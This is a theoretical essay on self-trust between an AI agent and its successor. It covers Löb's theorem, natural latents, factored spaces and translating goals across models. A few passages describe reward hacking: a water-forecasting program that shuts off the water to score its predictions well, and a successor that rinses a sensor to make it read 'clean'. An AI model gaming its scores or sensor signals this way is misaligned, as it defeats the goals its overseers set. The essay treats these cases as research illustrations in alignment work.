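The traffic equilibrium shows that a map can be accurate about a territory that reacts to it. This gives the program no reason to trust its successor's reasoning. Whether opening the valve poisons the supply doesn't depend on what anyone predicts, so there is no reaction to balance. If the program accepted its successor's conclusions at random, it would accept some false ones and still have no reason to believe the others.

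The equilibrium also concerns a single forecast, whereas the program needs assurance about every conclusion its successor might reach. Someone had to calculate the 62.5% figure from the two travel-time formulas, and a successor that mistakenly used 70% would produce trips of 24 and 21 minutes. An engineer can check this one calculation, but the Löbian obstacle is about trusting all of the successor's calculations in advance.

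Both problems involve self-reference. Löb's argument uses a statement about its own provability, much as the traffic forecast is about its own effects. But the statements that the program is meant to trust, such as "opening this valve is safe", need not refer to themselves. The self-reference comes from the theory's ability to describe its own proofs, and would remain even if nobody read the successor's predictions.

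### What makes a self-referential map good?

One of Demski's objections in the comments on Wentworth's essay is that a map's usefulness depends partly on its effects on the territory, so its maker has to avoid disastrous self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose the waterworks program publishes a forecast of tomorrow's supply. If it predicts a shortage, residents fill their bathtubs and the reservoir runs low. If it predicts plenty, nobody hoards and the supply lasts. Either forecast would be accurate, so the program can't use accuracy to choose between them.

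This is also a problem for the translation theorem on natural latents, which requires two agents to agree about the observables. Suppose the old program would predict a shortage and its successor would predict plenty. Each forecast would be right if residents read it, but the two programs disagree about tomorrow's reservoir level. The theorem applies only after somebody has settled which forecast the residents will read, and it offers no way to do so.

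Demski also doubted that the standard for scoring ordinary maps would carry over to self-referential ones. He pointed to a case described by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in which a person can improve her overall accuracy by believing something obviously false. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten other children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. Each of them will come out with probability one half if she is certain that the first child is there, but all ten will come out if she is certain that the first child is not there.

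A common way to score beliefs is to add up the squared differences between each probability and the truth, where a true statement counts as one and a false statement as zero. If Emily believes what she sees, the best she can do is assign probability one half to each of the other ten children, for a total error of $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$. If she denies that the first child is there, that belief adds an error of 1, but she can predict the other ten perfectly, so her total error is only 1. This scoring rule works well when beliefs don't affect what they are about, but here it gives her a better score for ignoring the evidence.

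A program scored on its forecasts of water use could exploit the same weakness by shutting off the water and predicting that nobody will use any. Wentworth asked what the traffic map's "utility function" should be, and expected the answer to come from the theory of ordinary maps. These cases suggest that the theory would also need a rule about which effects on the world a map may use to improve its score.

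### Would the answer still look like probability?

Demski's objection about the "kind of thing" a belief is goes further. Classical logic, in which every statement is true or false, is a reasonable starting point for ordinary maps. Paradoxes of self-reference might require a different logic, and perhaps also a different notion of abstraction. He pointed out that reflective oracles rescue probability only by unrealistic means. (Wentworth's essay rules out oracles too, because it requires a theory that a computer could carry out.)

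Demski also suggested that two things we call probability may be fundamentally different. A driver who doesn't know whether an accident has blocked the highway is uncertain about a fact. The traffic map's 62.5% is a choice about what to recommend to drivers who will react to the recommendation. A 62.5/37.5 split has about 0.95 bits of entropy whether it describes uncertainty or a choice, because entropy depends only on the probabilities. Inspecting the road could remove the driver's uncertainty, but it couldn't identify a single road that the map should recommend to everyone.

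Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem but was more confident that the solution would look like probability. He thought the field lacked an interpretation that would cover both uncertainty and the randomness in games. As evidence, he gave a puzzle in which someone rolls two dice, sees the result, and then wants to forget everything about their sum while remembering as much else as possible. The puzzle is what that person should then believe.

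Suppose the dice show 3 and 5. A commenter's solution, which Wentworth confirmed with one correction, is to pick a random pair of dice values for each of the other ten possible sums and mix these with the real pair. The person remembers all eleven pairs and gives each one the original probability of its sum, such as 5/36 for the pair that sums to 8. They have learned nothing about the sum, but they know that if it was 8, the dice showed 3 and 5. Their uncertainty has fallen from $\log_2 36$, or 5.17, bits before the roll to 3.27 bits, so they have kept 1.90 bits of information. If they had filled in the other pairs by a predictable rule, the real pair could have stood out and revealed the sum.

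The puzzle supports Wentworth's claim that throwing away information can require an agent to randomise its own beliefs, even without self-reference. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of probability are the same, because the random pairs hide a fact from the person who will later read them, while the random recommendations keep the drivers from all choosing the same road.

Demski acknowledged precedents for Wentworth's strategy. Logical induction's designers first found the right conditions for reasoning about mathematics in general, and good properties for self-reference followed. The philosopher Hartry Field worked on the paradox of how many grains make a heap, and his logic of vagueness led to a theory of self-referential truth. However, Demski noted that logical induction had to leave the Bayesian framework and that Field's work departed from classical logic. These examples give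 some reason to hope that self-reference can be left until later, though the resulting theory may not keep ordinary probability.

### One decision or many?

Wentworth and Demski also disagreed about whether to study single decisions or agents that learn over time. Wentworth imagined the universe as an enormous circuit and an agent as one finite piece of it, which takes in information, calculates for a while and outputs a decision. Demski compared an agent to a flow through a fluid. He argued that a reasoner that isn't logically omniscient can't be expected to get any particular decision right, because it may not have learned how to respond to that situation yet, so the only reasonable requirement is that it improve over time.

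Demski considered trust across time central because a theory that starts from a given decision problem leaves out how the agent got there and what it will become. He regarded existential risk from AI more as a failure to delegate safely than as a failure of decision theory or world-modeling.

Wentworth granted much of this and said Demski had largely convinced him of its importance. He still thought that nobody would make significant progress on learning agents without first understanding agents that decide once. As an analogy, he said that people worked out what cats want and can learn long before anyone knew about evolution. He also argued that a theory of effective single decisions would help researchers recognize what a learning process should produce.

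Demski replied that cats don't get everything right on the first try, and researchers had already studied single decisions much more than learning. But he conceded that theories about the long run tend to avoid finite problems, and said he had sometimes called the single decision the harder case.

Long-run guarantees do not help the waterworks program on the one day it hands over control. But a theory of one decision by one agent cannot express self-trust, which is a relation between an agent now and an agent later. Wentworth may still be right to work in the order he does, because a good account of single decisions could be a component of a theory of trust. The theory of trust would also need a further component, which his essay does not describe.

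### Two copies of one program

Wentworth's 2020 essay *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* applies abstraction directly to agents. It considers two copies of one program, where the outcome depends on what both copies do. Some decision theorists argue that each copy should act as if it were choosing for both. Wentworth hoped to reach a similar conclusion by asking when it is accurate to call running code an agent, without first deciding what an agent ought to do.

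He considers an abstraction valid when the details it leaves out are independent between components, given the high-level description. Once astronomers know each star's mass, position and momentum, the motion of the gas inside one star gives them almost no information about the gas inside another, so they can treat distant stars as points. For a program, the high-level description is "this output maximizes that objective", and the details are the loops, function calls and arithmetic that produce the output.

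Suppose two pumping stations run copies of the same program, which chooses the pump setting that gives the best water pressure. The program compares settings using one of two equally likely routines, and both routines always pick the same setting. An engineer who learns which routine one station uses also knows which routine the other uses. The stations' internal workings therefore share 1 bit of information that the high-level description does not account for, so the description is not a mediator in the terms of natural latents.

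Wentworth says that an abstraction of only one copy "leaks" in this way. If the engineer treats both copies and their source code as a single component, the shared details are all inside it and the leak disappears. Randomising each copy separately can also make the details of one independent of the other's. The problem arises only when the details are systematically related, so a chance match, such as two independent dice showing the same number, does no harm.

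Wentworth then pointed out "huge glaring holes" in his own argument. The water pressure depends on which settings the stations choose, and both routines choose the same ones, so it was unclear why an agent that cares about pressure should care about this leak. He tentatively answered that the agent should not treat its own behavior as already known, because of diagonalisation and logical uncertainty. The agent could then learn about the relationship between the copies' choices from the relationship between their internal workings. He was not satisfied with this answer, and called it "kind of embarrassing" that he couldn't yet see why it mattered whether this particular abstraction was valid.

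The difficulty is greater if the agent has read its own code. Wentworth's argument treats the program's structure as an uncertain variable, but his example also gives both copies full knowledge of the setup. Such an agent knows which routine the stations use, so the routine has zero entropy and the 1-bit leak disappears. The agent is uncertain only about which setting it will choose, and only because it hasn't finished the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, so the argument depends on a problem Wentworth hoped to postpone.

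He also raised the opposite case, in which two programs with unrelated code compute the same function, as the two formulas for pi do. The details of one program would reveal little about the details of the other, so an abstraction of one need not leak, yet their outputs always match. An agent that wants to know whether another program will choose as it does therefore needs to compare what the programs compute, because comparing their code may not be enough.

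If someone could fill these gaps, the approach would have an advantage. Researchers could define optimal behavior in advance, then ask whether a system can validly be described as making optimal decisions, instead of asking whether a given decision is optimal. But this would test whether a description fits, and the waterworks program would still have to reason correctly when it applied the test to its successor.

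### What the research plans set out to do

In *The Plan* (2021), one of his later research plans, Wentworth criticizes MIRI's work on tiling agents because it studies proof systems that prove things about their successors, which he considers too narrow a setup for a general theory of agents. He sees an agent that copies itself as a starting point for a model of evolution. Researchers could add small mutations to the copies and compare the model with real organisms.

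In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth wants a mathematical test that could find anything in a physics simulation that reliably copies itself, such as a bacterium, even if the copies aren't identical atom for atom. He estimates that about 80% of this problem is correctly defining what makes one thing a copy of another, which is a question about abstraction.

A good definition of a copy would help an agent recognize itself in the world and could help it check that a successor has kept its goals. But the Löbian obstacle arises even when the parent knows its successor is an exact copy. Bacteria avoid the obstacle because they divide without first evaluating their descendants' reasoning. The 80% estimate is therefore plausible for reproduction but doesn't apply to trust.

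According to a passage quoted in the comments on *The Plan 2022 Update*, Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all converged on roughly the same problem in abstraction by early 2022. Wentworth's attempt to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, "basically did not work", but a limited version worked quite well in a neural network that generates images.

By the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had the theorems on natural latents, which *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes as a major "foothold" and arguably the only rigorous one so far. The update lists what they consider the next obstacles: working out which ways of representing a latent are natural, how to find high-level laws like those for gases and circuits, and how the structure of an environment ends up inside a trained neural network. The list does not include self-reference or trust in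 successors.

One item on the list does matter for the waterworks program. Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to efficiently generate realistic low-level details from a high-level description. A successor that translates by simulation, generating the old program's test results from its own concepts, has to solve a problem of this kind. Progress could help preserve the meaning of "safe water", but it would not show that the successor's conclusions about safe water are true.

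The list of results in Shallow Review's survey page *Natural abstractions* reflects the priorities of a small field, so it is poor evidence that the problem of self-reference is insoluble. *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full-time. It describes their aim as explaining how a system's concepts form and how to translate between different sets of concepts. The listed results include natural latents, condensation and a theory of causality that comes closer to Wentworth's plan for self-referential maps.

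### Causality between levels of description

Wentworth's 2019 essay called for abstractions of causal models, so that an agent could use its map to work out what would happen if it acted differently. The usual causal model is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that such graphs generally fail when some variables are functions of others, as a gas's temperature is a function of the energies of its molecules.

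Suppose $X$ is a list of chlorine readings from ten sites, $Y$ is their average, and $Z$ is a noisy display of the average. Once the average is known, the individual readings add no information about the display, so $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$. The readings determine the average, so $Y$ and $Z$ are also independent given $X$. In a causal graph, these two facts together would imply that the display is independent of both the readings and the average, which is false. So no causal graph of these three variables can represent exactly the independences that hold among them.

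Garrabrant and colleagues start from a set of independent sources of randomness instead of a graph. This example has eleven sources, one for each reading and one for the noise in the display. Every variable, detailed or abstract, is a function of these sources. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of sources that determines it, so the history of the average contains the ten sources for the readings, and the history of the display contains all eleven. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories have no source in common.

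Conditioning on an event can enlarge a history. Suppose somebody flips two coins and reports that they match. The first coin now depends on the second, so its history given the report must include both flips. The full definition therefore also requires that conditioning create no dependence between the sources inside the history and those outside it. In the chlorine example, learning the average links the ten readings to one another but not to the noise, so the readings and the display have separate histories, as they should.

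The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are independent given it under every probability distribution in which the sources are independent. This excludes independence that depends on the exact probabilities. For example, if two coins are fair, whether they match is independent of how the first one landed. If the second coin has a 51% chance of heads, whether they match provides a little information about the first.

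Histories also give a notion of time, in which one variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. This helps resolve some loops between a map and its territory. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview about an earlier version of the theory, introduces the problem with a game of chess. A player's guess about the opponent's next move influences the player's own move, which then influences the opponent's move. In a factored space, the guess and the opponent's actual move are separate variables, so the guess can come first, then the player's move, then the opponent's, without a loop.

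This advances Wentworth's plan because it lets one model include both a system's details and its high-level description. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest only "more speculatively" that it may help explain self-referencing systems, which may have no distinct levels, such as language models that can be described as thinking about their own thinking. They prove no theorem about such systems.

The theory also has the same difficulty with mathematical facts as the theory of natural latents. A constant has an empty history, because no source of randomness is needed to determine it. The millionth digit of pi is therefore structurally independent of every variable, including itself. If the chess player's guess and the opponent's reply both result from fixed calculations, they are structurally independent too, even if the player guessed correctly by working out what the opponent would do. Likewise,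 if the waterworks program predicts what its successor's code would do with a given set of readings, the theory treats the prediction as independent of the code's actual output, which has an empty history.

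## Are shared concepts and self-trust formally separate problems?

Neither factored spaces nor natural latents give the waterworks program a reason to trust its successor, but this might only mean that the theory of abstraction is unfinished. A complete account of either shared concepts or self-trust might include the other. This is ruled out if the two problems are *independent*, meaning that someone could solve either one completely without solving the other. To show that they are independent, it is enough to give one example of each problem solved without the other.

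### From a proof to a safe valve

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 model, parent and successor have the same goal $G$ and write it in the same way. Suppose instead that the successor has a goal $G'$, which it states in terms of its own model of the world, and performs an action $b$ only after proving that $b$ achieves $G'$. To approve this successor, the parent needs two implications for every action:

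$$\text{Trust:}\quad \Box(b \text{ achieves } G') \to (b \text{ achieves } G')$$

$$\text{Translation:}\quad (b \text{ achieves } G') \to (b \text{ achieves } G)$$

Suppose the successor is an exact copy of the parent, with the same theory $T$, model and latents. Translation is trivial because $G'$ is $G$, and each agent's latents determine the other's without error. By Löb's theorem, the parent still cannot prove the trust implication for every action. The two agents share every concept, including soundness, so they mean the same thing by "$T$ is sound", but neither can prove it.

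The same pattern appears when agents use probability. Demski and colleagues prove theorems about an agent that judges all its present and future choices by one set of beliefs and one measure of value, so nothing needs translating. They still had to assume that the agent rates its later choices as highly as if it already knew them.

For the other direction, let the successor use Peano arithmetic and the parent use the stronger theory $T(1)$, which proves that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The parent can then prove the trust implication for every action at once. Whether it can prove the translation implication depends on the successor's concepts.

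Suppose the parent's model contains a water source that is equally likely to be clean or contaminated, and the parent's goal is a clean source. Two sensors each report the state of the source, and each is independently wrong 5.3% of the time, so they disagree about 10% of the time. The successor's model has no source. It treats the first sensor's reading as a coin flip and the second as a copy of the first that is wrong 10% of the time. The two models give the same probability to every pair of readings, and each has a latent that explains all the dependence between the sensors, but the successor's latent is the first reading.

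The translation theorem gives no guarantee here, because neither sensor alone determines the state of the source. Someone who knows the successor's latent still has about 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the parent's. The best available translation of "the source is clean" is "the first sensor reads clean", which is wrong 5.3% of the time. The successor might prove that rinsing the first sensor with bottled water will make it read clean. The parent can believe this without reservation, but the source may still be contaminated.

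In this example, the parent cannot get the translation by asking its trusted successor to work it out. The parent would accept any proof that $G'$ implies $G$, but the implication is false, so a sound successor cannot prove it.

### Goals that outlive their model

The parent and successor in this example at least agree about the sensors. A better model will usually make some different predictions too, and it may contain nothing that the old goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so an agent that adopts a quantum model has to reinterpret its goal before it can plan.

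Designers can avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which mean the same thing under any model. AIXI does this by maximizing the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent may be able to manipulate the signal instead, as the successor does when it rinses the sensor.

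He proposes translating the goal instead. His models have a finite number of hidden states, where each action changes the state and each state produces a sensor reading, perhaps at random. He maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and the new state's value is the average value of the old states under that distribution. To find this map, he also looks for one in the opposite direction and chooses the pair that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, applying an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as applying the action directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

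De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell when it is at either end, but the middle squares look alike. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs from random starting points, the method matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. It matched the new middle square to each of the old middle squares with probability about one half. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given full value to the new second square and about half to the new middle square. It is much harder to say whether that translation is right.

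De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Wentworth and Lorell similarly want to find scientific concepts that will carry over to future theories. Their theorem gives a guarantee that de Blanc's method lacks, but only for predictions on which the old and new models agree. Neither approach covers how an agent reasons with its model. Two agents could have identical tables of states and probabilities, and one could still make mistakes when using its table to plan.

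### What relabeling leaves unchanged

De Blanc requires his map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. Natural latents have the same property, since mediation and redundancy depend only on joint probabilities. A theory of translation needs this property because Alice and Bob may label everything differently. But it also prevents the theory from expressing the subject of Löb's theorem, which is what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

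Consider a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic, here called $T$, and also certain that $T$ is consistent. The reasoner is then equally certain of two sentences that Löb's theorem treats differently:

| Sentence $\varphi$ | Reasoner's probability for $\varphi$ | Does $T$ prove $\varphi$? | Does $T$ prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 \neq 1$ | 1 | Yes | Yes |
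| $T$ is consistent | 1 | No | No |

Both sentences are constants with zero entropy. Swapping them leaves every joint probability in the reasoner's model unchanged, so any condition on those probabilities that holds for one sentence holds for the other. But $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for only one of them, so no condition that depends only on the joint distribution can pick out the sentences for which $T$ proves this implication.

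Replacing mediation and redundancy with other conditions on the same probabilities would not help. The argument also applies to factored spaces, where both sentences have an empty history.

### Provability as a variable

A defender of the theory could reply that a model can include "$T$ proves $\varphi$" as a yes-or-no variable alongside $\varphi$. Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 50% to $\varphi$ being true and provable in $T$, 20% to its being true but unprovable, 30% to its being false and unprovable, and zero to its being false but provable. If the reasoner learns that $T$ proves $\varphi$, its probability for $\varphi$ rises from 70% to 100%.

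This reply is correct but incomplete. A probability distribution can assign probability 1 to the soundness of $T$ for every sentence at once, and Löb's theorem allows this because it limits only what $T$ can prove about itself. The reasoner is like the parent that uses $T(1)$ and trusts a successor with a weaker theory.

Self-trust requires a different variable, which records whether *this reasoner* is certain of $\varphi$. If the reasoner can form self-referential sentences and its certainty meets the derivability conditions, Löb's theorem applies to its certainty just as it applies to provability. The reasoner can then be certain that "if I am certain of $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only if it is also certain of $\varphi$.

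Ahrenbach finds this problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, and also in Kraus and Lehmann's system for human-like agents, where an agent believes that all its own beliefs are true. Banning self-referential sentences would avoid the problem, but logicians often add self-reference on purpose. The usual definition of common knowledge, for example, amounts to "$\varphi$ is true, and everybody knows this sentence". Limiting computing power doesn't avoid the problem either, because Critch's version of Löb's theorem covers bounded reasoners.

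A variable about the reasoner's own confidence therefore avoids the obstacle only if it violates one of the conditions. Armstrong's *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013) shows that a tiny violation is enough. The usual proof of Löb's theorem requires the reasoner to know its own probabilities exactly, which the approximate reflection principle does not allow.

Armstrong also gives a direct counterexample. Let $F$ be a contradiction. The reasoner can prove that $F$ is false, so it can prove that it gives "not $F$" a probability of at least 99%. It knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to one, so it can prove that its probability for $F$ is at most 1%. The condition in "if my probability for $F$ is at least 95%, then $F$ is true" is therefore provably false, so the reasoner can prove the whole statement. If Löb's theorem held for 95% confidence, the reasoner would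 also have to prove $F$, which it has already disproved.

The theory $T$ proves that $0 \neq 1$, but it cannot prove that it does not also prove $0 = 1$, because that would require proving its own consistency. A probabilistic reasoner can infer the corresponding fact about itself from the rule that probabilities add up to one.

High confidence violates another of Löb's conditions too. Someone who is 95% sure of $x$ and 95% sure that $x$ implies $y$ may be only 90% sure of $y$, so confidence weakens as it passes along a chain of reasoning. Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* uses a milder condition that survives: if the system can *prove* that $x$ implies $y$, then confidence in $x$ brings confidence in $y$. Let $Bx$ mean that the probability of $x$ is above some fixed threshold. Demski derives the following rule, a probabilistic version of a result about proofs called Payor's lemma:

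$$\text{If the system proves } B(Bx \to x) \to x, \text{ then it proves } x.$$

The rule can replace Löb's theorem in the game where two programs read each other's code and decide whether to cooperate. Let $x$ be the claim that both cooperate, and let each program cooperate if it is confident that $Bx \to x$. The rule then implies that both cooperate. Demski was not sure his assumptions were safe, because they require the reasoner to know the laws its own probabilities obey. He left open whether a full set of such laws is consistent.

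Adding a variable for provability or confidence therefore does not determine which of these conditions the reasoner's confidence satisfies. A joint distribution over "$x$" and "I am confident of $x$" doesn't even make the second variable about the reasoner's confidence, since a variable about something else could have the same probabilities. Something more has to connect the variable to the distribution it describes.

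### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969, the mathematician William Lawvere worked out what this kind of connection involves. His fixed-point theorem gives a common form to the diagonal arguments of Cantor, Gödel and others. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) begins with a version about tables.

Suppose three programs each predict whether each of the three will open a certain valve:

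| | About A | About B | About C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's predictions** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **B's predictions** | No | No | Yes |
| **C's predictions** | Yes | Yes | No |

The diagonal contains each program's prediction about itself, which is yes for A, no for B and no for C. Reversing these gives no, yes, yes. This pattern differs from A's row in the first column, B's in the second and C's in the third, so it matches no row of the table. Adding a fourth program with the missing row would also add a fourth column, and reversing the new diagonal would give another missing row.

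In general, let $A$ be a set of names that label both the rows and the columns, let $B$ be the set of possible entries, and let $E(a, x)$ be the entry in row $a$ and column $x$. The theorem states that if every function from $A$ to $B$ appears as a row, then every function $g$ from $B$ to itself has a fixed point, an entry that $g$ leaves unchanged. To prove it, apply $g$ to the diagonal to get the function $h(x) = g(E(x, x))$. By assumption, $h$ is one of the rows. If its name is $a$, then

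$$E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)),$$

so $E(a, a)$ is a fixed point of $g$. Swapping yes and no has no fixed point, so no table of yes-or-no answers can contain every possible row.

The same argument shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* applies the scheme to many such results and concludes that none of them is a real paradox. Each marks a limit, and a contradiction arises only if someone assumes that a system can exceed it.

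The construction can also produce something useful, the self-referential sentence in Löb's proof. In arithmetic, let the entries be sentences, treat two sentences as equal if $T$ proves them equivalent, and let $g$ turn a sentence $\psi$ into "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Löb's sentence is a fixed point of $g$. Higuchi warns that the diagonal construction is not enough to prove results like Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Such proofs also need facts about provability, which in Löb's case are the derivability conditions.

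Self-reference can also arise through another agent. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) extend Lawvere's argument to a two-player puzzle in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*. Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that his assumption is wrong. Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong? Either answer leads to a contradiction. A parent and a successor that model each other could run into the same problem even if neither thinks directly about itself.

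### Names and evaluation

A theory can construct a diagonal only if it has names for the things it describes and a way to evaluate those things with names as inputs. A theory of random variables has neither. A random variable assigns a value to each outcome, and a distribution assigns a probability to each event. An outcome, such as the source being contaminated, is not the name of a random variable or a distribution. The waterworks program's distribution over water quality therefore cannot take a description of itself as input.

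If each outcome also names a variable, some variables will lack names because there are too many of them. For example, three outcomes allow eight different yes-or-no variables. By Lawvere's theorem, some yes-or-no variable lacks a name even when the set of outcomes is infinite. Higuchi shows that a table with a row for each outcome can include every function from outcomes to entries only when there is just one possible entry. A theory of self-reference therefore has to restrict which variables get names.

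Higuchi gives an example of a restriction that works. Each object is a set of whole numbers, and each number encodes an instruction such as "always output 4" or "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". A set of instructions is also a set of numbers, so it can be the input to another set or to itself. Every function that builds its output by rules like these has a name. However, enlarging the input of such a function can add to the output but never remove anything from it. A waterworks program limited to these functions could keep a growing list of valves it had found to be safe, but it could not define a list of all the other valves.

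Computer programs are a more familiar choice, with source code as the name and running the code as the evaluation. No program that always finishes can evaluate every yes-or-no program that always finishes. A logical inductor avoids this limit by using estimates that improve over time, and a reflective oracle avoids it by answering some questions at random.

Names also have to preserve distinctions that probabilities don't capture. If $T$ proves that two sentences are equivalent, a coherent reasoner who accepts $T$ treats them as the same event. But the two sentences have different code numbers, so a statement about code numbers can be true of one and false of the other. Self-reference in arithmetic uses these numbers, so it depends on how a sentence is written. A theory that is invariant under relabeling omits this information by design.

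A reasoner that has names for its own beliefs may not yet be able to use them. On any given day, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and Demski and colleagues point out that a sentence listing all those prices would be far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced. An appendix to their work describes an unpublished proposal by Eisenstat, *Bayesian logical induction*, which adds rules for these long sentences. The changes in the inductor's beliefs then become ordinary Bayesian updates on what it observes about its own later prices. This could help a theory of abstraction, because the theorems on natural latents need a coherent distribution over some set of observables, and Eisenstat's construction would supply one for a reasoner that is still calculating.

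### Independent but compatible

Although the two problems are independent, a single agent can solve both, at least for one replacement. Suppose the parent uses $T(1)$, the successor uses Peano arithmetic, and each sensor alone reveals exactly whether the water is safe, with the readings otherwise unrelated. Safety is then a natural latent, so it is a function of any latent with which the successor could explain the readings. If the parent can prove which function this is, it can use that function to define $G'$ and prove both the trust and the translation implications.

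With probability, the two kinds of guarantee combine less neatly. Suppose the successor pursues the best translation of the parent's goal into its own concepts, and let $C$ be the event that it is confident of success. Self-trust might guarantee that, given $C$, the translated goal $G'$ holds with probability at least $p - \delta$, where $p$ is the successor's confidence and $\delta$ is a small error. If the successor's latent leaves $\varepsilon$ bits of uncertainty about the parent's, the translation is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon/2$. Together these give

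$$P(G \mid C) \;\ge\; p - \delta - \frac{\varepsilon}{2\,P(C)}.$$

Dividing by $P(C)$ is necessary because the translation guarantee averages over all situations, while the parent cares about the ones in which the successor acts, and all the errors could fall there. Suppose $p$ is 99%, $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 bits, so the translation is wrong at most 1% of the time. If the successor is confident half the time, its actions achieve the parent's goal with probability at least 97%. If it is confident only 2% of the time, the guaranteed probability falls to 49%. This worst case is plausible because a successor that searches widely for ways to satisfy $G'$ may well find the unusual ones that do not satisfy $G$, such as rinsing the sensor.

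A combined theory would therefore need a translation theorem that still holds after the successor has chosen what to do. The parent's distribution would also have to include the event $C$. Because $C$ is a fact about the successor's probabilities, the theory would need names for those probabilities and a way to evaluate them. If the parent cannot run its successor's code to the end, both guarantees would have to hold under limited computing power.

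Demski and colleagues' definition of trust would suit such a theory. One agent trusts another if, given a particular set of possible modifications to the other agent, it would choose none of them. The two need not be versions of the same agent, so the definition also covers a person deciding whether to trust an AI. A parent that found its successor's reasoning flawless but its idea of safe water slightly wrong would want to change that idea, and so would not trust the successor. Trust in this sense therefore already requires concepts to translate correctly between agents. The theorems proved so far don't address translation, because they assume both agents have the same beliefs and goals.
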